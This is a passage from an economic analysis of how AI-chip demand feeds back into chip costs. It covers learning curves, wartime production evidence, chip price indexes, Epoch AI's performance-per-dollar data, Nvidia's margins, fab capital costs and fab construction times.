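cost = B × e^(−mt)

X = A × e^(gt)

Rearranging the equation for X to give t, then substituting that into the equation for cost, gives a cost proportional to X^(−m/g). This is Wright's law with b equal to m/g, derived without assuming that output affects cost. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their data, and that the measured values of b were close to m/g.

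If a chip's cumulative output doubles every two years and its cost falls by 20 per cent over the same interval, experience and elapsed time explain the decline equally well. They give different forecasts, however, for a four-year boom in which cumulative output doubles every year. If experience drives the cost, it falls by 59 per cent over the four years. If time drives it, the cost falls by 36 per cent, as it would have without the boom. If each accounts for half of the historical decline, the fall is 49 per cent.

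Causation can also run from cost to output, since customers buy more when prices fall. The economist William Nordhaus showed how this can make learning appear to occur when it has not. Suppose cost falls by 10 per cent a year regardless of output, demand would grow by 20 per cent a year at constant prices, and each 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by 1.8 per cent. Output then grows by 20 + 1.8 × 10 = 38 per cent a year. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output gets a b of 10 ÷ 38, or 0.26, and reports a learning rate of 17 per cent when the true rate is zero.

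### Wartime factories

Separating the effect of experience from that of time requires a period when output changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War. The army ordered what it needed for the battlefield, and from March 1942 its criteria for awarding contracts put speed of delivery first and left out price. Output of many weapons rose steeply and then fell, so cumulative output didn't follow a smooth exponential path.

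Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month in September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed to build each car kept falling more or less continuously, in line with the total number built.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the monthly change in cost was associated with growth in experience and how much would have occurred anyway. The table gives their results, with learning rates calculated from their coefficients.

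| What the data measure | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the cost fall due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues concluded that experience and time had contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. This is stronger evidence that a surge in demand can lower costs than an ordinary experience curve provides, but it also shows that a simple curve exaggerates the effect. When they left time out of a standard regression on labour hours, they got a learning rate of 20 per cent, the same as Irwin and Klenow's average for DRAM.

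The evidence for an equal split is stronger in some of the three datasets than in others. Aircraft dominate the labour data, and factories were also installing more machinery, which reduces labour hours without necessarily reducing total cost by as much. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when the model allowed each branch its own time trend, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original result. Lafond and colleagues tried many assumptions about how much experience factories had before the war, and found that only implausible ones put time's share above about 70 per cent.

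The study doesn't identify what caused either effect. Experience could reflect practice on the factory floor or research that grew along with production, and Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research data for individual products. They also warn that wartime production used mostly fixed designs, which limits how well the results apply to products that go through successive designs, as chips do.

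### What doubling AI chip output would do

The historical learning rate applies to cumulative output, which takes longer to double than annual output. Suppose a fab process has run for two years at 100,000 wafers a year, and AI chips use a quarter of the wafers. If AI chip output doubles in the third year and nothing else changes, cumulative output reaches 325,000 wafers instead of 300,000. At a 20 per cent learning rate, this reduces the cost by 2.5 per cent. If AI chips used every wafer, the reduction would be 9 per cent.

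A longer boom could double the number of wafers that a process makes over its lifetime. If the full 20 per cent rate applied, its chips would end up 20 per cent cheaper than without the boom. If half of the historical fall was due to time, as the wartime data suggest, they would be about 11 per cent cheaper. The lower figure seems a better guide for AI chips, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Irwin and Klenow's average hardly changed when they allowed for time, which points to a larger effect, while the wartime estimates of 4 per cent for total cost and 7 per cent for contract prices point to a smaller one.

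Much of this gain disappears when the next process generation arrives. Doubling the output of one generation doesn't make the next one 11 per cent cheaper unless its output also doubles. An industry that doubled its output with each generation would make chips about 11 per cent cheaper per generation. Over the three to five years that Irwin and Klenow give for a DRAM generation, this is 2 to 4 per cent a year, a small addition to the 27.5 per cent annual improvement in performance per dollar that *GATE* assumes. A boom that increased output eightfold per generation would bring three doublings instead of one, but the annual improvement would still be well below 27.5 per cent.

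These restarts probably affect memory more than logic. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, so Irwin and Klenow's finding that little learning carries over between generations applies most directly to it, although their data end in 1992. For processors, the results of Goldberg and colleagues suggest that TSMC keeps some of what it learns. This would make a new generation cheaper at the start, but a sudden increase in output would then lower costs less, because each doubling of experience would take more chips. A company that starts with experience equivalent to 1 million chips must make another million to double it, compared with 10,000 if it starts with 10,000.

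Because TSMC is dominant, it gains the experience directly instead of having to pick up a third of it from competitors. But a large part of any extra output would come from new fabs, and it isn't clear how much experience transfers between plants. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who said that their plants in Germany and Vermont quickly shared improvements in yield. They also cite a study of Japanese chipmakers that found learning only partly transferable because yields depended on conditions in each plant. Their own data covered firms, not plants, so they couldn't settle the question.

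Lower manufacturing costs may also have little effect on what buyers pay. Production costs Nvidia $25 for every $100 of sales, so an 11 per cent fall in that cost would save it $2.75. If Nvidia passed on the whole saving, its prices would fall by less than 3 per cent, and it has little reason to pass on even that when customers want more chips than it can supply.

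## How fast performance per dollar has improved

Better research and more manufacturing experience speed up the loop only if buyers get more computing for each dollar. Economists have tried to measure this for decades, mostly using the microprocessors in personal computers. Their estimates for the early 2010s range from 4 to 72 per cent a year, largely because they adjust for quality in different ways. The data on AI chips cover a much shorter period but are more relevant to the loop.

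### Comparing the prices of two chips

Suppose a company sold chip A last year for $200, and A does 100 units of work a second. This year it still sells A for $200, but it also sells chip B, which does 200 units a second, for $240.

A matched-model index compares only products on sale in both years. If the only such product is an older chip whose price has stayed the same, the index shows no change, even if buyers can now get a new chip with twice the performance for 20 per cent more money.

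A hedonic index estimates what B would have cost last year. An economist collects the prices of many chips and fits an equation such as:

log(price) = c + b × log(performance) + d × (1 for this year, 0 for last year)

Here b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip in the same year, and d measures how the price of a given level of performance changed between years. If the data show that doubling performance adds 50 per cent to the price, B would have cost $300 last year. It actually costs $240, so its quality-adjusted price has fallen by 20 per cent. An index that also included A's unchanged price would show a smaller fall.

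A third method is to divide performance by price. A dollar bought 0.5 units of performance last year and buys 0.83 units with chip B this year, a rise of 67 per cent. The hedonic index shows a smaller gain because buyers in this example won't pay twice as much for a chip that is twice as fast. For AI, total operations matter more because many chips can share a job, so the simple ratio is closer to the right measure for a model of the loop.

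The percentage fall in price also understates the percentage gain in performance per dollar. If the price of a given amount of performance falls by 20 per cent, a dollar buys 25 per cent more (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If it falls by 50 per cent, a dollar buys twice as much.

### Why microprocessor studies disagree

The rate at which chip prices fall has varied over time. The quality-adjusted price of integrated circuits fell by about 22 per cent a year from 1975 to 1994, 47 per cent a year from 1994 to 2001 and 28 per cent a year from 2001 to 2004. The rate varied more for microprocessors. Faster technical progress explains part of the acceleration in the 1990s, when chipmakers began to introduce a new manufacturing generation every two years instead of every three. But they kept to the two-year cycle after 2001, when prices fell more slowly.

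The official US producer price index later showed the decline in chip prices almost stopping. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that this was mostly a measurement error. Intel, the dominant microprocessor maker, used to cut the list price of a chip as it aged. Every desktop chip it launched in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about 20 per cent of those launched after 2009 did. A matched-model index follows the same chips over time, so it misses the gain in performance per dollar when a company launches a better chip without cutting the prices of its old ones.

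Byrne and colleagues built a hedonic price index, measuring chip quality by scores on standard computing tests and favouring prices from early in each chip's life. Their index fell by 42 per cent a year between 2009 and 2013, compared with 6 per cent for the official index. When they replaced the test scores with technical characteristics such as clock speed, their index's decline slowed sharply after 2004, much as the official index's did.

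Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, defended including chips' technical characteristics in price indexes. His own index used Intel's list prices and about a dozen features of each chip, including clock speed, memory, number of cores and power use, and it fell by only 3.5 per cent a year between late 2010 and mid-2014. He argued that features affect a chip's production cost as well as its speed, so an index that omits them can show a fall in price when only the features have changed. In a simulation where the true price fall was $10, a regression that included only speed estimated a fall of $75.

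That is a danger, but Flamm's method may err in the other direction. His equation gives each family of chip designs its own price level. If Intel launches a better family at the old price, the equation can attribute the improvement to the family instead of recording a lower price. This may be why his hedonic index fell only slightly faster than his matched-model index, which fell by 2.3 per cent a year.

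| Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices | Period | Annual price fall | Equivalent gain in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier indexes | 1988–1994 | 30% | 43% |
| Earlier indexes | 1994–2001 | 63% | 170% |
| Earlier indexes | 2001–2004 | 40% | 67% |
| Official US index | 2009–2013 | 6% | 6% |
| Byrne and colleagues | 2009–2013 | 42% | 72% |
| Flamm | 2010–2014 | 3.5% | 4% |

List prices and measured performance provide a rough check that doesn't rely on the regressions. Byrne and colleagues report that the average list price of newly launched chips fell by 11 per cent a year from 2000 to 2013, with no slowdown towards the end, and that performance rose by 29 per cent a year from 2004 to 2013. Flamm's figures for performance growth from 2005 to 2016 are 17 to 25 per cent a year, depending on the test. Combining these numbers gives a gain in performance per dollar of about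 31 to 45 per cent a year. Customers may have paid less than list price, and a shift towards cheaper models could distort the average. Even so, 4 and 72 per cent both look like poor estimates of how fast the number of operations per dollar grew.

### The slowdown in cost per transistor

Prices depend partly on how much a company chooses to charge, so Flamm also looked at manufacturing costs. He used an identity:

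cost per transistor = cost of processing an area of wafer × area per transistor

Each new manufacturing generation traditionally made the smallest features on a chip 30 per cent narrower, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, the cost per transistor also halves. It then falls by 21 per cent a year if a new generation arrives every three years, or by 29 per cent a year if one arrives every two.

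The cost of processing a given area of wafer rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014, while the area per transistor shrank about 23-fold, according to figures Intel gave its shareholders in 2015. Cost per transistor therefore fell about ninefold, or 17 per cent a year. In earlier decades, chipmakers had offset rising costs by moving to larger wafers. They last did so around 2002, and never adopted the next size, which Intel had expected to use by 2012.

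Costs then became harder to cut. A Samsung manager said in 2015 that the company's cost per transistor had risen in the latest generation. Nvidia and AMD skipped a generation, keeping their graphics processors on the same process from 2011 to 2016. Intel forecast in 2015 that its next generation would cut cost per transistor by 21 per cent a year, but a two-year delay lowered that to 9.7 per cent a year, even if the process met its cost target.

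Intel's figures need some caution. In 2012 it told investors that its costs had fallen by around 30 per cent a year in the mid-2000s, but its 2015 figures put the annual fall over the same period at only 12 to 18 per cent. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched to a theoretical measure of transistor density. His evidence shows that the old rate of cost reduction had ended by the late 2010s, but it does not cover the generations that TSMC uses for today's AI chips, so it does not show how fast costs have fallen since.

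### What a dollar of AI chips buys

Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them, so chips that sell in larger numbers affect the result more. The calculation covers 24 chip models sold between 2023 and 2025. Performance is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. Spending is in constant 2025 dollars and covers the chip or module, not the rest of the server.

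On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49 per cent as the current figure in November 2026. The rate is 45 per cent without the inflation adjustment.

Performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, while most spending went on Nvidia's H100 and closely related chips. Customers then switched mainly to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the chips they bought in 2025 delivered 91 per cent more performance per dollar than those they bought in 2024. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose 2.7-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the two contributed almost equally to growth in computing power. In 2023, higher spending had provided nearly all of that growth.

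Twelve quarters that include one big change of chip generation are too few to estimate the long-run rate very precisely. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a growth rate of 40 per cent a year instead of 49. The same comparison for the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately gives 46 per cent, so the trend doesn't depend on buyers switching to other suppliers. The rate is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, an increase of about 49 per cent a year.

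Like Epoch AI's sales estimates, the series misses most changes in a given chip's price, and it ends too early to show the full effect of the 2025–2026 rise in memory prices.

### Where the gains came from

The GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100, or 7.6 doublings in nine years. Its price is about 5.5 times as high after inflation, so performance per dollar has doubled about 5.2 times.

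Transistor density can explain at most 4.5 doublings, and only if it kept doubling every two years, as in the Moore's law data that Bloom and colleagues used. At least three more doublings must have come from other sources, presumably more silicon in each module and designs better suited to AI arithmetic. Extra silicon raises the cost, so it improves performance per chip much more than performance per dollar.

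Each manufacturing generation can increase density again, though these gains now cost more and have at times taken longer. Design can also keep improving performance, but only if engineers keep finding new improvements. Microprocessor makers relied on higher clock speeds until about 2004, when the chips became too hot. They then put several cores on each chip, which helped only software whose work could be split between cores. Flamm found that performance growth fell from around 60 per cent a year in the late 1990s to 17–25 per cent after 2005. AI chips have avoided part of this problem because AI work is unusually easy to split up, but their designers could run out of easy improvements too.

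Lower-precision arithmetic is a more limited source of improvement. A chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and AI models often work well with the shorter numbers. Epoch AI multiplies operations by bit width, so this switch alone does not raise its estimate of 49 per cent a year. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also excludes the effect because it counts only 32-bit operations. If AI developers moved from 16 to 8 bits over three years, operations per dollar would grow by about 88 per cent a year during the switch and then return to 49 per cent. Some chips already support 4-bit numbers, whose length can be halved only twice more, to a single bit.

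Savings in manufacturing cost can also be one-off. Flamm reports that a set of photomasks, which carry the circuit patterns, costs $10–18 million for a 14-nanometre chip. This works out to $2,000–3,600 per wafer if the set is used for 5,000 wafers, but only $100–180 if it is used for 100,000. Processing each wafer costs roughly another $6,000–10,000. An AI boom can raise a chip's volume from 5,000 wafers to 100,000, but further growth then saves almost nothing per wafer on masks.

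Peak operations also leave out memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model can run. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of computing power therefore rose by about 77 per cent. This matters for revenue because customers pay for the models' output, not peak operations. But one year of data on a new measure isn't enough to project a trend.

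### When margins absorb the gain

A manufacturer that makes chips more cheaply can keep some of the saving. The memory maker Micron's cost per transistor fell by about 25 per cent a year from 2001 to 2004, but its price per transistor fell by only 17 per cent a year because its markup recovered from a slump. A dollar therefore bought 20 per cent more transistors each year, when it would have bought 33 per cent more if Micron had sold at cost.

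Falling markups make chip prices fall faster than technology alone would explain. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that this happened at Intel during the 1990s. Nearly all of the rest of the price decline came from better chips rather than a lower cost per chip.

Nvidia's margins are large enough for either effect to matter a great deal. Suppose that the GB300 earns the company's overall gross margin of 74.8 per cent (the margin on a single product may be quite different). Every $100 of GB300s then costs about $25 to produce. Now suppose a new chip delivers the same performance for 30 per cent less, or about $17.60. The buyer's gain depends on what Nvidia charges:

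| Nvidia's pricing | Price | Gross margin | Buyer's gain in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same percentage margin | $70 | 75% | 43% |
| Passes on only the dollars it saves | $92 | 81% | 8% |
| Keeps the same price | $100 | 82% | 0% |

If competition instead reduced the margin on the original chip to 50 per cent, its price would fall to about $50 and performance per dollar would double without any technical progress. But Nvidia could not repeat this for long, because even selling at cost would give buyers only four times the current performance per dollar, or two doublings.

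Some buyers already avoid most of this margin by designing their own chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but this compares what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU with the market price of the GB300. Without the 74.8 per cent margin, the GB300 would deliver about 1.6 times as much performance per dollar as the TPU. Google's advantage therefore seems to come from avoiding Nvidia's margin, not from cheaper manufacturing, and a company can gain this advantage only once.

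### Which series to use

A model of the loop should use the performance that AI companies get per dollar they spend, so Epoch AI's series fits best. If the model counts spending in current dollars, the matching rate is 45 per cent a year rather than 49 per cent, which is adjusted for inflation. The microprocessor indexes measure a different product, and some also measure the value that buyers put on speed. Cost per transistor is useful for a model that estimates margins separately, but it leaves out most of the gains from chip design.

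A forecaster should be reluctant to assume that the 45 per cent rate will last far beyond the next chip generation or two. The 27.5 per cent that *GATE* assumes is a reasonable lower case, and improvement can be slower still between generations, as it was from 2023 to mid-2024, when the rate was 6 per cent. The table applies the identity for growth in computing power to all three rates.

| Annual gain in performance per dollar | Doubling time if spending is flat | Doubling time if spending doubles every year | Growth over five years if spending doubles every year |
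|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12 years | 11 months | 43-fold |
| 27.5% | 2.9 years | 8.9 months | 108-fold |
| 45% | 1.9 years | 7.8 months | 205-fold |

While spending doubles every year, the computing power that companies buy doubles about a month sooner if performance per dollar improves by 45 per cent a year rather than 27.5 per cent. After five years, the faster rate lets them buy almost twice as much computing power. If spending stopped growing, the computing power they buy would double about a year sooner at the faster rate.

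## What capital spending buys, and how long it takes

Buyers who spend more on chips get more of them only if chipmakers' capital spending (capex) on fabs has been high enough. How much output capex adds, and how soon, depends on what a fab costs, how long it takes to build and how much its owner is willing to risk.

### From a budget to finished wafers

A new fab starts with a site and permits. Builders then put up the shell and the cleanroom, where the air is heavily filtered to keep dust from ruining the wafers. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the shell at 20 to 40 per cent of a new plant's capital cost. Machines account for most of the rest, and they are hard to move. One EUV lithography system travels in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

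Technicians connect each machine to power, water, gases and chemicals, then adjust it using test wafers. During qualification, engineers check that the whole line makes chips to specification, and customers test samples before accepting large deliveries. Output then climbs for a year or more as the company adds machines and raises the yield.

Only part of a chipmaker's capital budget goes on this sequence. TSMC allocated 70–80 per cent of its 2026 budget to advanced processes, about 10 per cent to specialty processes, and 10–20 per cent to packaging, testing, photomasks and other items (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Roughly $7.5 billion of every $10 billion therefore goes towards advanced wafers. At the estimated cost of a 2-nanometre fab, that would pay for capacity of about 13,000 wafers a month.

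Running a fab over its lifetime costs about as much as building and equipping it. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* estimates that equipment makes up roughly 35 per cent of the average cost of production over a plant's lifetime and construction another 10–15 per cent. Materials account for 25 per cent, and utilities, maintenance and labour for the rest.

### The price of capacity

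Analysts measure a fab's capacity by the number of wafers it can start each month. Dividing the investment in a fab by that number gives the cost of adding capacity for one more wafer every month.

The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that a 2-nanometre fab with a capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion, compared with $20 billion for a similar 3-nanometre fab (Tom's Hardware, *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*). Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* gives about $16 billion for the same capacity at 5 nanometres and $28–30 billion at 2 nanometres and A16, a later version of the 2-nanometre process. For 5 nanometres, TSMC itself announced around $17 billion for over 80,000 wafers a month in Taiwan and $12 billion for 20,000 in Arizona (SemiAnalysis, *TSMC 3nm fab costs*).

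Older processes are far cheaper. Many of them use wafers 200 millimetres across instead of 300. *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026), from SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment makers, forecasts $7.6 billion of equipment spending on these fabs in 2026 and a 3 per cent rise in capacity to 7.9 million wafers a month. That is about $33,000 for each wafer of added monthly capacity, or $74,000 when adjusted to the area of a 300-millimetre wafer. The figure leaves out buildings but includes replacements for worn-out machines, so the equipment cost of expansion alone is lower.

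| Process | Source of the estimate | Investment per wafer of monthly capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Older processes, adjusted to 300 mm | SEMI | $74,000 (equipment only) |
| 5 nm, Taiwan | SemiAnalysis | $210,000 |
| 5 nm, general | Creative Strategies | $320,000 |
| 5 nm, Arizona plan | SemiAnalysis | $600,000 |
| 3 nm | IBS | $400,000 |
| 2 nm | IBS | $560,000 |
| 2 nm and A16 | Creative Strategies | $560,000–600,000 |

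The three figures for 5 nanometres differ by a factor of almost three. A plant for 20,000 wafers a month spreads the cost of its shared facilities over a quarter of the Taiwanese site's output, and building in Arizona costs more anyway. Creative Strategies pieced its numbers together from many sources and trusts the upward trend more than the exact levels, which seems the right way to read all of these estimates.

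### Rock's law

Gordon Moore, the Intel founder behind Moore's law, also proposed that the cost of a fab doubles every four years, an idea he credited to Intel board member Arthur Rock. The economics blog Conversable Economist describes this in its summary of a 2025 article by Albrecht, Manne and colleagues.

Doubling every four years, as Rock's law predicts, means growth of 19 per cent a year, but recent estimates imply slower growth. TSMC began volume production at 3 nanometres in late 2022 and at 2 nanometres in late 2025, so the 40 per cent cost increase that IBS reports took about three years. At that rate, costs double roughly every six years. But IBS compares fabs of equal capacity. Rock's law describes the price of a whole fab, which has also risen because companies have built bigger ones.

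As fab costs rise, the same spending adds less wafer capacity. A company that spent $20 billion to add capacity for 50,000 3-nanometre wafers a month would have to spend $28 billion, or 40 per cent more, to add capacity for the same number of 2-nanometre wafers.

For most of the industry's history this didn't matter much, because each generation of chips fitted many more transistors on a wafer. If a new process doubles the number of transistors per wafer and the fab costs 40 per cent more, the investment needed per transistor falls by 30 per cent. Between 2007 and 2025, annual global capital spending on chips rose about 3.6-fold before adjusting for inflation, and wafer capacity rose about 2.3-fold. Even if the average number of transistors per wafer doubled only every five years, far slower than Moore's law, the number of transistors the industry could make would still have risen 28-fold.

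In the newest processes, higher density offsets much less of the rise in the cost of capacity. TSMC expects A14, which it plans to bring into volume production in 2028, to be close to 20 per cent denser than its 2-nanometre process. If the cost of capacity rises by another 40 per cent, investment per transistor will rise by about 17 per cent. A14 could still lower the cost of computing, even with capital cost per transistor no longer falling, since TSMC also promises faster or more efficient transistors and designers may find better uses for them.

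### Capital intensity

Capital intensity is capital spending as a share of revenue, and it links the income side of the loop to the factories.

The share of revenue that chip companies put into capital spending varies widely with their place in the supply chain. For US companies it has averaged between 10 and 15 per cent over the past 20 years, according to the US Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook*. That average includes designers such as Nvidia that own no fabs. For TSMC the share is typically 30–50 per cent, according to Albrecht and colleagues. In the first half of 2026, TSMC's capital spending was $26.8 billion, or 35 per cent of its $76.1 billion revenue.

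US semiconductor companies' capital spending grew by 5.2 per cent a year from 2001 to 2024, to $49.5 billion, while their research spending grew by 7.5 per cent a year, to $70.0 billion. Capital spending grew more slowly partly because companies moved towards designing chips and paying foundries to make them, so their capital spending is a poor guide to investment worldwide.

The research firm Semiconductor Intelligence estimates that worldwide semiconductor capital spending rose 7 per cent to $166 billion in 2025, according to *Semiconductor capex to jump 20 percent in 2026* (van Gerven, 2026). SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports that chip sales rose 25.6 per cent to $791.7 billion in the same year. Capital spending therefore fell from about 25 to 21 per cent of sales during an AI boom.

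One year is weak evidence, since investment lags behind sales and Semiconductor Intelligence expects investment to rise 20 per cent in 2026. Still, TSMC seems to want its revenue to keep growing faster than its capital spending. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that this had happened in recent years and would continue if the company did its job well. He expected no sudden surge in capital intensity. A forecast that chipmakers will invest a rising share of their revenue therefore conflicts with the plans of TSMC, the most important chipmaker.

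### How much capacity the money has bought

Chipmakers increased wafer capacity by close to 10 per cent or more a year between 2003 and 2007, according to the SEMI analyst Dieseldorff, but growth since then has averaged less than 5 per cent.

The table combines SEMI's capacity figures with the available estimates of world capital spending. Capacity is in 200-millimetre equivalents, so a 300-millimetre wafer counts as 2.25. The early spending figures come from Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMI sees positive growth for CapEX* (2010), except the 2008 figure, which is calculated from the 29 per cent cut reported by the trade site Electronics Media. The capacity figures for 2007 and 2008 come from SEMI (2008), and those for 2024 and 2025 come from a SEMI forecast (2024).

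| Year | Capital spending | In 2025 dollars | Wafer capacity per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $46 billion | $69 billion | 14.7 million |
| 2008 | $33 billion | $48 billion | 15.6 million |
| 2009 | $16 billion | $24 billion | 15.4 million |
| 2010 (forecast) | $31 billion | $45 billion | 16.1 million |
| 2024 | $155 billion | $159 billion | 31.5 million (forecast) |
| 2025 | $166 billion | $166 billion | 33.7 million (forecast) |

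These numbers imply a long-run elasticity of wafer capacity to real capital spending. None of the sources publishes one, so what follows is new arithmetic on their figures. The deflator is the US GDP price index, which rose by about 50 per cent between 2007 and 2025. Over that period real spending rose 2.41-fold and capacity 2.29-fold:

elasticity = log(2.29) ÷ log(2.41) ≈ 0.94

The elasticity depends heavily on the starting year, because 2007 was the peak of a boom. Spending averaged $46 billion a year in 2025 dollars over 2007–2010, a period that covers the boom, the slump and the start of the recovery. Measured from that average, spending rose 3.6-fold and capacity 2.2-fold, which gives an elasticity of only 0.61.

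A fair range for the long-run elasticity of wafer capacity with respect to real capital spending seems to be roughly 0.6 to 0.9. An industry that doubled its real capital spending and kept it there would therefore eventually have between 50 and 90 per cent more wafer capacity.

This range is uncertain for several reasons. The early figures cover spending on fabs, while the later ones cover all capital spending by chip companies, though the difference may be modest. SEMI's figures put equipment spending in 2025 at $123 billion. If buildings made up 20 per cent of fab spending, the total would be $154 billion, not far from the $166 billion under the broader measure. SEMI's definitions of capacity also vary. pcsemicon (2010), a blog on the chip industry, reported a version that excluded discretes (simple components such as single power transistors) and put capacity at 14.4 million wafers at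 the end of 2010, compared with 16.1 million in the table. Joining the narrower early series to the broader later one would overstate growth.

The elasticity also depends on the deflator. An index of fab costs would rise faster than the GDP index, so using it would show less growth in real spending and give a higher elasticity. But that higher figure would exclude the effect of rising fab costs (Rock's law), and those costs still have to be paid in a feedback loop that runs on money.

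Much of the capital spending went on replacing older capacity with more advanced capacity, an improvement that a count of wafers doesn't measure. Chipmakers would have gained more wafers if they had spent it all on more fabs of an existing type. In 2025 they were due to add about 2.2 million wafers of monthly capacity, compared with about 2.1 million in 2007, for 2.4 times as much money after inflation.

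AI chips depend on advanced manufacturing capacity, which has grown faster than total capacity. In 2024, SEMI expected capacity at 5 nanometres and below to rise by 13 per cent, about twice as fast as the total. Nobody publishes long series of spending and capacity for leading-edge fabs alone, and the elasticity for those fabs could be well outside the range of 0.6 to 0.9.

Capacity responds much less to spending over a single year. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) projects that equipment spending will rise by 29 per cent in 2026, to $159 billion, and by 14 per cent in 2027, while capacity will grow by only 5 and 6 per cent. Dividing 5 by 29 gives 0.17, but this ratio is hardly an elasticity, because much of the equipment bought in 2026 won't reach full production until later.

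### Construction and ramp times

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Full output therefore comes three to five years after the decision to build. If demand doubled every year, it would grow to 8 to 32 times its original level in that time.

Wei gave a longer figure in July, saying that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new technology such as A14, build the capacity and ramp it up. The shorter time applies when a chipmaker adds capacity for a process it already has, and the longer one when revenue has to pay for a new generation from the start.

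Records of completed fabs roughly support Wei's range. VerWey examined about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or just under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. This average excludes permits and preparation before construction and the ramp after production starts.

| Region | Average days from construction to first production |
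|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| South-East Asia | 781 |

The gap between American and Taiwanese fab construction times has widened, which 30-year averages do not show. Average construction time in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while Taiwan's rose from 610 to 642, leaving American fabs nine months slower to build. China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. VerWey partly attributes the American slowdown to US permit rules, but the number of American projects also fell from 55 to 22, so builders had less practice and the 2010s average is based on few cases.

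More recent American projects have also run late. The market researcher TrendForce reported that TSMC's first Arizona plant fell a year behind schedule, that Intel moved the opening of its Ohio plant from 2025 to the end of 2026, and that Samsung postponed its Texas plant while it waited for a subsidy. Samsung's delay had more to do with money than with construction, which shows that a company can slow a project for commercial reasons.

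A fab's size seems to affect its construction time less than its location does. In the five places that built fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month, average construction times ranged from 655 to 731 days, hardly longer than for fabs in general. A boom could therefore bring larger fabs without much longer construction times, provided enough builders and machines were available.

Chipmakers can shorten the wait by putting up buildings before they need them, but machines and qualification still take time. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but didn't plan volume production there until the second half of 2027. Expanding an existing site, which VerWey's data exclude, may also be quicker.

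Chipmakers can get some additional output without building a new fab. In the same calls, Wei described converting 5-nanometre machines to make 3-nanometre chips and getting more wafers from existing lines. These measures take effect within months or a couple of years, but conversion adds 3-nanometre capacity by reducing 5-nanometre capacity.

### Why chipmakers hold back

A fab has to stay busy to pay for itself. IBS estimates that each wafer of monthly capacity at 2 nanometres costs $560,000. Over five years that capacity can produce 60 wafers, so if the owner writes off the whole investment in that time, each wafer carries about $9,300 of capital cost. If customers want only 60 per cent of the output, the capital cost per wafer rises to about $15,600. The owner saves on materials when the fab is partly idle, but has already paid for the machines.

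The owner also can't easily recover the money by selling the plant. EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers, describes a market in which thriftier companies buy second-hand fabs instead of building new ones. That market suits older processes. A leading-edge fab has very few potential buyers, and they would be least interested during a slump, when an owner would want to sell.

Chipmakers have been through such slumps, including one during the financial crisis. Capacity grew by 17 per cent in 2007, and in mid-2008 the industry's plans implied capacity of almost 19 million wafers a month by the end of 2010. A year later, SEMI had cut that projection to about 16 million, as pcsemicon (2009) reported. Capital spending in 2009 was little more than a third of its 2007 level, and companies closed 27 volume fabs, including a state-of-the-art one.

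Chipmakers then ran short of capacity. By the second quarter of 2010, wafer starts had risen 64 per cent from their low in early 2009, and chipmakers were using 95.6 per cent of their total capacity and 98.7 per cent of their capacity for the most advanced processes, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *IC capacity nears 100%* (2010). The shortage was part of the usual chip investment cycle, in which companies build during a boom, the fabs open after demand has weakened, and the cuts that follow leave too little capacity for the recovery.

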